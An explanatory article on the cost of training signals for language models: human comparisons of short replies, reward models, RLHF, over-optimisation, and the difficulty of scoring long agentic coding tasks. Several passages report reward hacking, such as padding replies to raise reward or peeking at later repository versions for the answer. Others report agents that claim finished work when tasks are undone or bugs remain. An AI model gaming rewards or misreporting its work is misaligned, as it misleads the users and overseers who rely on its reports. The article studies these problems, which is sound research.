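# Why human ratings of short replies were cheap training signals and long autonomous tasks were expensive ones

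## Training signals and the claim about their price

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and coding assistants that open files, run programs and repair software with little supervision. The later stages of building a model depend on training signals, which are any information about which of the model's behaviours was better. For years the cheapest signal was a person's quick choice between two short replies. A score for hours of independent work cost far more, because somebody first had to build an environment for the work and a way to check the result. One explanation for why language models could argue persuasively before they could reliably finish long jobs is this difference in price.

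### How developers make a language model

Training begins with prediction. Developers take a very large collection of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the model gives a higher probability to each word that really comes next. The model's probability for a text of $T$ words is a product of one-word predictions,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

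and training pushes this product up for text that people actually wrote. This stage, pretraining, needs no judge, since the next word of the document is already the answer. The collection contains speeches, advertisements and newspaper columns as well as computer code, so the model picks up a good deal about how people argue before anyone rates a single reply.

A pretrained model is better at continuing text than at answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then went off topic to the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

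The next stage is imitation, in which people or stronger models write examples of a request followed by a good reply. Developers train the model on these examples with the same next-word objective, but score only its predictions of the words in the reply. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT inherited, needed about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them machine-written. After this stage and the ones that follow it, Tülu 3 answered the question about 2006 in two sentences and stopped. But each example shows only one acceptable reply, so it gives the model no information about which of two decent replies is better or which replies to avoid.

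Reinforcement learning fills that gap. The model produces outputs, each one receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Lambert's simple example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. After many rounds, it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, though nobody demonstrated this. The thermostat needed only a score, which leaves the questions of where scores come from and what each one costs.

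Training signals are free in Atari games because the game already keeps score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed that reinforcement learning's recent successes had come from domains with a well-specified score, and that it was unclear how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Open-ended language tasks posed a similar problem. Formulas existed for grading translations and summaries, but in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) were interested in tasks for which such formulas are poor proxies, so they used human judgments.

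Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call the period of training on human text, examples and preferences the era of human data. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they place it between an era of simulation, which included the Go program AlphaGo, and an era of experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a program that learned mathematics by interacting with a formal proving system. On this account, the field moved away from automatic scores when it turned to language and later returned to them.

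### Two replies and a broken program

Suppose a prompt asks a model to argue for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre at busy hours. The model writes two replies of about 150 words each. Reply A gives a figure for traffic speeds and discusses the cost to poorer drivers. Reply B opens with a child who has asthma and ends with a confident appeal. A rater, who may be a paid contractor or a volunteer, reads both and picks the better one. This choice, called a comparison, takes a minute or two and requires only a web page.

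Each comparison covers only two replies, while reinforcement learning goes through far more text than anyone could read. The training runs of Ziegler and colleagues went through two million continuations or summaries, but they used only 5,000 human choices for the simplest tasks, each among four short continuations. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict as a single number how much raters would like a given reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores higher. Christiano and colleagues used a learned reward because direct human scoring was "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. With it, people had to look at less than 1% of what the agents did.

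Suppose a booking program crashes every 29 February, and the prompt asks the model to fix it. The model works as an agent, issuing commands and using the results of each to choose the next. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI after interviews with 18 people in the industry, describe what training on such a task requires. The agent works in an environment, which consists of a copy of the code repository from before the fix, an operating system, and tools for reading files and running programs. A grader, which can be a test, a program or a judging model, scores the result. Here it runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which must now pass, and the tests that already passed, which must still pass. One complete run is called an attempt (engineers also say "rollout"), and the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

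The score is 1 if every test passes and usually 0 otherwise, though Lambert notes that some set-ups give partial credit for the proportion of tests passed. This score is a verifiable reward because a program computes it by checking the result, without human judgment at that point. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy described training on verifiable rewards as that year's major new stage in making language models. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some make better design trade-offs, but plain unit tests give them all the same score.

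The two jobs also differ in whether one step affects the next. In standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up the whole episode, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. In the repair job, every command changes what the agent sees next. The agent has to find the faulty function, reproduce the crash, edit the code, run the tests and fix whatever the edit broke. An early wrong guess about the cause can waste all the work that follows.

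The agent then gets a single score at the end, which is nearly always 0 while the agent is still weak. This sparse reward is a problem because some widely used training algorithms improve a model by comparing different attempts at the same task. Barber and Denain point out that when every attempt fails, the comparison gives no training signal, but the developer still pays for the computing.

A comparison, by contrast, usually provides some signal. If a rater reads two clumsy defences of the congestion charge, one will probably be less clumsy. Christiano and colleagues saw the benefit in Enduro, an Atari driving game in which random play rarely overtakes another car. A standard algorithm struggled to learn from the game's own score. Human raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent that learned from their choices did better. Raters could in principle reward progress on a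 half-finished software repair too, but highly paid people would first have to spend time reading and understanding the code.

Either signal can fail through reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Lambert describes models that learn to write long, confident-sounding replies, which raise the reward model's score without being more helpful. A researcher told Barber and Denain about models that, when given a repair task, look into later versions of the repository, which may already contain the solution.

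### The claim as a chain of four steps

The claim about price can now be put in order:

1. A person can judge a short reply quickly.
2. Comparisons of short replies therefore became plentiful.
3. Training on those comparisons pushed models towards what raters like.
4. Long tasks had no signal of similar price, so competence at them came later.

Wages, reading times and dataset sizes can settle the claims about cost, namely that short replies were quick to judge and comparisons were plentiful. The claim that ratings pushed models towards what raters like is about effects, since cheap data could in principle have piled up and changed models very little. The statement about long tasks combines a claim about cost, that they lacked a cheap signal, with a causal claim, introduced by "so". The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because long tasks might be difficult to learn however much is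 spent on training signals.

Before the claim was made, Christiano (2019) argued more broadly in *What failure looks like* that societies could come to serious harm by pursuing goals that are easy to measure at the expense of more important ones that are not. It is easy to measure whether a reply persuades a reader to support the congestion charge, but much harder to measure whether it helps the reader work out if the charge is a good idea, and a rater with two minutes can't do it.

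In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) made most of this argument about language models. Barnes argued that persuasion suits machine learning because it works over a short horizon and yields plentiful feedback. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, each ending with a person reporting an opinion. Long-horizon planning would take longer to develop, so AI might be good at persuasion for several years before it was good at planning. In what Barnes called "very made-up numbers", the essay put a 15% chance on highly competent persuasion being possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, and 30% on each of two milder forms, a companion and an assistant.

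Price is only one part of that argument. Barnes also thought persuasion had an advantage because there were proficient humans to imitate, and because learning from even a reward based on someone's opinion several days later would be much easier than learning to act in the world for days to years. Neither reason depends on what raters are paid. If these two reasons matter most, models would have become persuasive first even if graders for long tasks had been free.

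### Approval and changed belief

Rhetoric, the skill that supposedly came early, here means writing text whose success depends on a reader's approval or changed belief. Both replies about the congestion charge qualify. The bug fix does not, because the booking program crashes or runs regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Rhetoric in this sense can be honest or dishonest. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes that the literature on AI likewise uses "persuasion" for both rational and manipulative methods, and that there may be no sharp line between them, for instance when a writer picks only the facts that suit the case.

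A comparison records only the rater's approval, which is easy to confuse with a change in belief. A rater who has always supported the congestion charge may pick Reply B without changing their mind about anything. An opponent may find Reply A irritating and mark it down, then come round to its view a month later.

Changes in belief have to be measured differently. In experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute, participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 stances on various issues. The researchers then compared participants' average opinion after the conversation with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This method still measures only what people report, and Barnes had warned that what people say they believe right after an attempt to persuade them may not be what they actually believe.

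Liking and influence can move in opposite directions. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports studies over time in which people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. A rater's click would not have recorded that. Millions of comparisons therefore directly train a model to write replies that raters approve of. Any pressure to write replies that change minds is indirect, and its strength depends on how often the replies raters approve of also change minds.

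## Collecting human ratings, and how the cost grows with length

A rater can choose between two short replies in a minute or two, but a developer has to do, and pay for, a good deal of work before that choice is useful for training. The work starts with prompts, which determine the subjects the model is trained on. Some projects prepare them in advance. In others, the rater makes them up while chatting with the model, and the conversation continues from whichever reply the rater chose. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book on RLHF, Lambert mentions the open question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. Someone whose prompt argues for a congestion charge, for example, may prefer the reply that agrees. A second person could judge instead, but there isn't time to bring one in during a live conversation.

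The developer then runs its current model on each prompt and keeps two replies, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Lambert stresses that the replies should come from the model in training or a close relative, because every model has its own habits and comparisons of another model's replies do less to correct them. Comparisons therefore go out of date as the model improves, and Meta collected them for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

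Raters also need instructions, which can be long and full of corner cases. OpenAI published the ones it wrote for InstructGPT. In another OpenAI study, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), raters judged summaries of novels and parts of novels mainly by whether they covered what mattered, matched the text, and made sense on their own. The instructions also asked raters to choose the summary that made better use of its length, because a longer summary usually contains more and raters may prefer it for that alone.

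Raters can score each reply from 1 to 5, or they can rank two replies on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point ranking scale allows a tie, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and forces a choice. Lambert reports that developers usually train on rankings and often keep only part of what the rater recorded. Anthropic's early work used the eight-point scale, then kept only which reply the rater preferred.

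Raters need checking as well. Wu and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, often had a second rater comment on the first one's work, and stayed in touch with them over Slack. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and admitted only those who passed an exam. These raters still agreed on only about 70% of comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. With that much disagreement, a developer needs many comparisons to find a reliable pattern.

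Many developers buy human ratings from a specialist vendor. Lambert says a typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that a smaller one costs about $500,000. The buyer spends the first weeks mostly on calibration, reviewing the early batches, tightening the instructions, and discarding a larger share than in later weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the deliveries continue anyway, and raters keep comparing replies from a model the team no longer trusts. Developers need to book raters with mathematics or coding skills weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of comparisons probably never reach a final model.

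So the cheapness is in the single comparison. A programme of them takes a budget and a staff that many research groups don't have.

### Prices for people and for AI raters

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used 2023 price lists to work out the price of one comparison, in which a rater reads a Reddit post and two summaries of it, 304 words in total on average. Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for human labelling, or $0.67 per comparison. The same comparison cost $0.06 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. That price covers running each comparison twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because language models tend to favour a reply for its position. The human figure leaves out the cost of training raters, and because labelling is priced per word, it doubles when the text doubles in length.

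Very short texts cost less. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid German speakers £9 an hour to label TikTok comments, which had a median length of 14 words in the full collection. For each comment, the raters answered yes or no on whether it referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. They labelled comments rather than comparing them, so the study gives only a rough idea of the minimum a human judgement of text might cost.

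| Source | What the rater judged | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | Two summaries of a Reddit post | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Bansal and colleagues, 2024 | Two short summaries or chat replies | $0.36 (two raters) | $0.002 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, April 2026 | One short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Lambert, 2026 | One comparison | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 |

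The human prices cover different jobs, so they don't show a trend. Lambert gives the highest prices but also says the cost of human labour has stayed roughly constant. These prices are probably higher because developers now send people harder prompts, which need more time and expertise. At $1 to $10 per comparison, a $500,000 contract would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons.

The change appears in the AI column, where an AI rater was about eleven times cheaper than a person on Lee and colleagues' figures and is at least a hundred times cheaper on Lambert's. Lee and colleagues also trained one model on human comparisons and another on comparisons by PaLM 2, a Google language model, and people liked the two models' summaries equally well. By 2023, having an AI judge a short reply already cost much less than paying a person to do it.

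Developers still buy human comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that people are noisy but not very biased, while AI raters are consistent but biased, so they can repeat the same error throughout the data. For example, in September 2026 Arena, a company that runs a public voting site for AI models, reported that language model judges preferred their own replies 70% more often than people did.

Some comparisons need no judge. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can pair a right solution with a wrong one. A developer can also ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with G, then ask again without that rule, and mark the first poem as the better reply to the full request.

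### Buttons and public votes

Users rate replies for free. Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown two replies for users to choose between. Some training algorithms can use a thumbs-up on its own, without a second reply for comparison. Lambert shows a pair from ChatGPT so similar in content that choosing between them would have provided little information.

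Arena ranks models using votes from the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads two replies from unnamed models and votes for one. In April 2025 the site, then called LMArena, had over 3 million votes. *$100M in eight months* (Angelopoulos, 2026), a letter from Arena's chief executive, reports over 82 million votes from more than 700 million conversations by the end of June 2026. That total includes votes on images and video as well as text. At $1 each, that many comparisons would cost $82 million.

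For training, a free vote has drawbacks that a paid comparison doesn't. Visitors choose the prompts, so a developer who needs comparisons on tax law can't order them. The two replies usually come from different companies' models, but a developer wants comparisons between replies from its own models. Votes also take time to build up, and since July 2026 Arena has published automatic scores for use in the meantime. The votes can still serve as training data. In October 2026 Arena reported training image generators on 5 million of its votes, together with scores from written checklists, and one of the generators rose to second place in Arena's ranking of image models.

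### Reading time

Most of the expense of a comparison can lie in reading. In the book study, raters worked at the lowest level on passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is roughly a page. Wu and colleagues estimated 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to choose between two summaries of it. Writing a summary took 4 minutes. Raters usually made three comparisons per passage and read the passage only once. If reading takes $R$ minutes, each choice takes $c$ minutes, and the rater makes $k$ comparisons of summaries of the same text, the time per comparison is

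$$t = \frac{R}{k} + c.$$

With $R = 2.5$, $k = 3$ and $c = 1.5$, this gives about 2.3 minutes. The measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes, perhaps because three summaries make three pairs, and after comparing one pair a rater has already read one of the summaries in each of the other two.

A whole novel took over 12 hours to read. With three comparisons per book, the formula gives more than four hours per comparison. A hundred comparisons per book would reduce that to about nine minutes, but they would all concern one novel, and Wu and colleagues warn that comparisons sharing a text are more correlated. Covering a variety of novels therefore requires much more reading time. The study's raters produced about 100,000 comparisons and written summaries of short texts. In the same hours, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

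Wu and colleagues got round this by splitting the books, which averaged more than 100,000 words:

1. A program cut each book into about 200 passages.
2. The model summarised every passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group.
4. The process continued upwards until one summary covered the whole book.

At every level, the rater saw a text of at most a few pages and two summaries of it, and could choose between them in minutes. A model trained on only one small part of this structure, the opening passages and the first summary of their summaries, summarized whole books about as well as one trained on all of it. The skill it learned from quick comparisons of short texts carried over to much longer ones.

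The method saved reading time but made mistakes harder to catch. Raters judged each summary only against the text directly in front of them, which at the upper levels was itself a set of machine-written summaries. If the model had confused two characters in chapter 3, a rater at a higher level had no way to notice. Mistakes accumulated, and summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, and on average they were still clearly worse than the ones people wrote. To measure this, the researchers needed people to read whole books, which the method had avoided. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which at 12 hours a book is nearly a thousand hours.

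The study also tested whether raters' time was better spent comparing summaries or writing them. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer, and less when the result is easy to predict. A written summary may carry thousands of bits, so by this measure writing should be a much better use of raters' time.

Wu and colleagues found that, on single passages, a model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. At the speeds they measured, collecting 10,000 comparisons takes about 300 hours, while writing 10,000 summaries takes nearly 1,100. Once a developer has several thousand written summaries, an hour spent comparing summaries therefore improves the model more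 than another hour spent writing them. The passages were about a page long and the model had 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact point at which comparisons become more useful may differ for other text lengths and larger models. But the result helps explain why developers collected so many comparisons.

Comparisons take longer well before texts reach book length. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters chose the better of two long answers to deliberately hard questions about a document. Each choice took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes. The raters reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A longer answer has more good and bad parts to weigh against each other, so the choice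 was still difficult even with the extra time.

At Barnes's wage of $20 an hour, comparing two short summaries costs about $0.60 in labour, close to Lee and colleagues' $0.67. Comparing two long answers costs about $2.30, and reading one novel costs $240.

Because raters spend most of their time reading, it makes sense to collect more feedback from each reading. CH-Wang and colleagues also asked raters to highlight the phrases they liked or disliked and to say why, which took only 9% longer than choosing alone. A language model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, and each rewrite was paired with the version before it, which served as the worse reply. One rated pair of answers yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. Human judges preferred the model trained on the rewrites to one trained on the plain choices. The experiment was small, with 277 annotated answers, and used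 a model of 8 billion parameters.

### Rating the result of a long job

WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, falls between the short reply and the long task. It was a language model that answered questions by browsing the web in a series of dependent steps, but OpenAI trained it partly on human comparisons of its final answers. A rater who compares final answers doesn't have to follow the browsing, so the cost depends on how long the answers are and how hard they are to check, and hardly at all on how many pages the model visited.

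This makes the cost of judging a job depend less on the job's length. A day's research that ends in two paragraphs may be cheap to rate, at least if the rater doesn't check the facts. The leap-year bug is different because the final result is code that a rater would have to understand or run. A choice between final results also reveals very little about the steps that led to them. If WebGPT's answer lost because of one bad search early on, the rater's choice didn't identify that search.

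Arena moved away from paired votes as the jobs got longer. Code Arena, which tests models that write software as agents, opened in November 2025 with leaderboards still based on paired votes. Agent Mode followed in 2026 and lets visitors hand over jobs such as building a website. Arena stopped using paired votes for its main ranking there. It explains in its help pages, updated in November 2026, that users now work with a single agent in one long thread, sometimes over hundreds of turns. A paired vote would presumably require users to supervise two such threads at once.

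Instead, each session goes to a randomly chosen model, and Arena compares how the sessions turn out. It currently averages four measures:

- how often users confirm that a task is done
- whether they praise the work more than they complain about it
- whether the agent's next response after a correction satisfies them
- how quickly the agent recovers when one of its own commands fails

The last measure needs no human opinion. The other three come from what people click or type while doing their own work, so nobody has to be paid to read the sessions. Because models are assigned at random, a model whose sessions go better than average probably caused the difference, though it takes many sessions to show this. In one week Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks, and an average session included about 16 tool uses.

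No vendor could sell feedback at this scale, but each piece of it is coarse. An approval covers everything the agent did on the task, and the user may not have checked much of it. Arena found that some agents left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, and a user who believes them may click approve.

Arena has brought back paired votes in Agent Mode for requests that call for a picture. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), since 21 October users making these requests may get two versions and vote for the one they prefer, a choice they can make at a glance.

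## Turning ratings into a score for any reply

During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score replies that no rater has read.

A reward model can score replies that nobody has rated because it is built from a pretrained language model. Developers replace the language model's usual output, a probability for each possible next word, with a single number. Pretraining has already taught the model to distinguish a polite reply from a rude one, or an answer from a digression, so the human comparisons only have to teach it how much such differences matter to raters. The model can then give a sensible score to a new reply about parking fees, based on what it has in common with rated replies about congestion charges. The score is less trustworthy for a reply unlike any the raters saw.

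### From a choice to a number

Raters supply choices, not scores, so the developer needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a rater prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

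Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to Reply A, the argument for a congestion charge with the traffic figures, and 0.2 to Reply B, the one about the child with asthma. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose Reply A 73% of the time. Training compares this prediction with what the rater did, using the loss

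$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the rater chose A, and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. This raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's, with a larger adjustment when the prediction was wrong.

| Difference in scores | Predicted chance of choosing the higher-scored reply | Loss if the rater chooses it | Loss if the rater chooses the other |
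|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

The formula also assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift over time, depend on how the choice is framed, and can be circular. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Helpfulness, honesty, tone and length all go into the same score, as do the rater's culture and mood. The reward model can only learn some average of these, and the next stage of training optimizes hard for that average.

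### One prompt, one reply, one score

With the reward model finished, reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle:

1. A program draws a prompt from a stored collection, and the language model writes a reply.
2. The reward model scores the reply.
3. The program subtracts a penalty if the language model has drifted from its starting version.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters, making replies that did better than expected more probable and the others less so.

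The penalty compares the reply's probability under the current model, $\pi$, with its probability under the starting model, $\pi_0$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If a reply that scores 1.2 has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3, which lowers the score to 0.9. The model can still move towards high-scoring replies, but larger changes need larger gains in score to offset the penalty.

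The model writes one reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Engineers call this set-up a bandit, after the slot machine, because there is one pull and one payout. Although the model chooses the words of a reply in turn, it receives no outside input between them. The score applies to the finished reply, which the reward model has read in full, so training doesn't have to work out which of fifty commands deserved the credit, as it might in a long autonomous task.

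### InstructGPT

OpenAI used this approach to train InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The company started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, and smaller versions of it. It hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers, and screened them partly on how well they identified harmful outputs. Most prompts came from customers of OpenAI's commercial service.

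For each of the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's data, a contractor ranked between 4 and 9 replies. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the whole set yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reinforcement stage then used another 31,000 prompts with no human ratings.

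The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, because a smaller model needed less computing and training one with 175 billion could be unstable. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640, about 60 times as much.

For that outlay, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Such a large gain is less surprising because InstructGPT was trained to win the approval of raters like these. But a separate group of raters, who had supplied none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT about as strongly, so the reward model had evidently learned more than the tastes of the 40 people who supplied the data.

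Accuracy improved as well. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters could catch these errors by checking the answer against the prompt. On a test of common misconceptions the gains were small, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

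The model also picked up a fault, probably from the instructions to raters. Raters had been told to reward humility about what is known, and InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying it had no single answer and listing several. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters tended to favour hedged replies and that the reward model learned to score hedging highly. If so, it would have given hedged replies higher scores even when the question had a clear answer.

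### When the score rises and quality falls

This problem is an example of over-optimisation. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but past some point the replies get worse.

Measuring this with people would take a great many ratings, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to pick the better reply in each pair and trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model while checking the gold score, which stood in for true quality.

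They measured how far the language model had moved by the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty, a quantity known as the KL divergence. With $d$ as its square root, true quality relative to the starting model followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The first curve describes a cruder method than reinforcement learning. The language model writes $n$ replies, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger reward models remained more reliable under the same amount of optimization.

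Gao and colleagues use the length of replies to illustrate why quality falls. Among the replies that raters saw, longer ones may usually have been better, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Training then produces replies longer than any in the comparisons, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps.

In their experiments, the drift penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited the damage but didn't improve quality for a given amount of drift, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. By contrast, their formula predicts extra quality of $b' d \log k$ if a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons of new replies at each stage. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape from stage to stage. The predicted gain is a second reason, besides the staleness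 of old comparisons, to collect comparisons in batches, as Meta did for Llama 2.

How far it is safe to go also depends on the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out what happens above that. For $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain is at most roughly

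$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is how much true quality varies between replies, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The comparisons in effect let a developer pick the best item from a random pile, and the best item improves slowly as the pile grows. A developer should therefore let the permitted drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Less wastes some of the data, and more invites over-optimisation.

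Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. It fitted the results closely, while a straight line fitted them badly. Under this formula, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the attainable gain by about 40%, or somewhat more if different prompts have little in common. That complicates the claim about price. If returns diminish this quickly, a developer who could afford only several thousand comparisons of long tasks might still get much of the benefit, provided each was as informative as a comparison of short replies.

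### Scoring a whole attempt

Informative comparisons are much harder to get for long attempts. Suppose a developer asks raters to compare two attempts to fix the leap-year bug. In the coding data from *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), seven out of eight attempts were longer than 32,000 tokens, or more than 50 of the page-long passages in OpenAI's book study. At that study's reading speed, a rater would need over four hours to read two attempts of that length, though a programmer might skim much of the text.

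Rating the steps takes experts. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people with computing degrees marked every step of 1,000 attempts as helpful, neutral or harmful. They had to pass a test and complete a tutorial first. Pilot studies showed that the harder tasks were still ambiguous, so the researchers also gave the raters official solutions and the opinions of three language models. Two experts marked each attempt, and they agreed on 89% of the steps. In total, the experts labelled 8,509 steps from 200 different tasks, whereas InstructGPT's raters had covered 33,000 prompts.

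The labels also show how easy it is to miss a mistake in the middle of an attempt. In one of the four groups of tasks, which tested the use of software tools over several turns, 64% of the steps in failed attempts were correct and useful, so a reader who sampled a few steps would mostly see competent work. The three language models, which were among the leading ones at the time, matched the experts' final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, and models in general leaned towards marking steps as correct.

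The text may not even contain the outcome. A reply about the congestion charge is the finished product, but an agent's record only describes what it did to a program or a website. The agent may report that it fixed the leap-year bug when the bug is still in the file on disk. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses this for agents that operate graphical interfaces by using another agent as the judge, which can inspect the environment before it decides. The environment must therefore be running during judging, a requirement that doesn't apply to short replies.

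Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested existing reward models, including ones that write out their reasoning, and general language models acting as judges on pairs of attempts. In some pairs, a fluent final answer contradicted what the agent's own tools had returned. Accuracy fell sharply on long attempts for all of the models. People who checked a sample of the pairs agreed well, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.86, so the right choice was usually clear to a careful reader.

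Reward models built for the purpose have done better. Shum and colleagues trained one to read a complete attempt at a software repair and estimate the probability that it succeeded. They needed more than 20,000 labelled attempts for reliable results. With fewer than 5,000, giving the reward model more attempts to choose from could make its choice worse, because it could select a single bad attempt that it had mistakenly scored highly.

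They tested the finished model on 500 real software problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% with one attempt at each, and 74.6% when it made 32 attempts and the reward model picked one. For the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the figure rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), another model judged whether coding attempts had succeeded, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 57% to 78%.

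Picking a good attempt is easier than supplying a training signal. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking. Training against one went smoothly, but training against the other collapsed. The second model gave many failed attempts high scores and many successful ones low scores. Those errors matter little when only the top choice counts, but they mislead a model that learns from every score.

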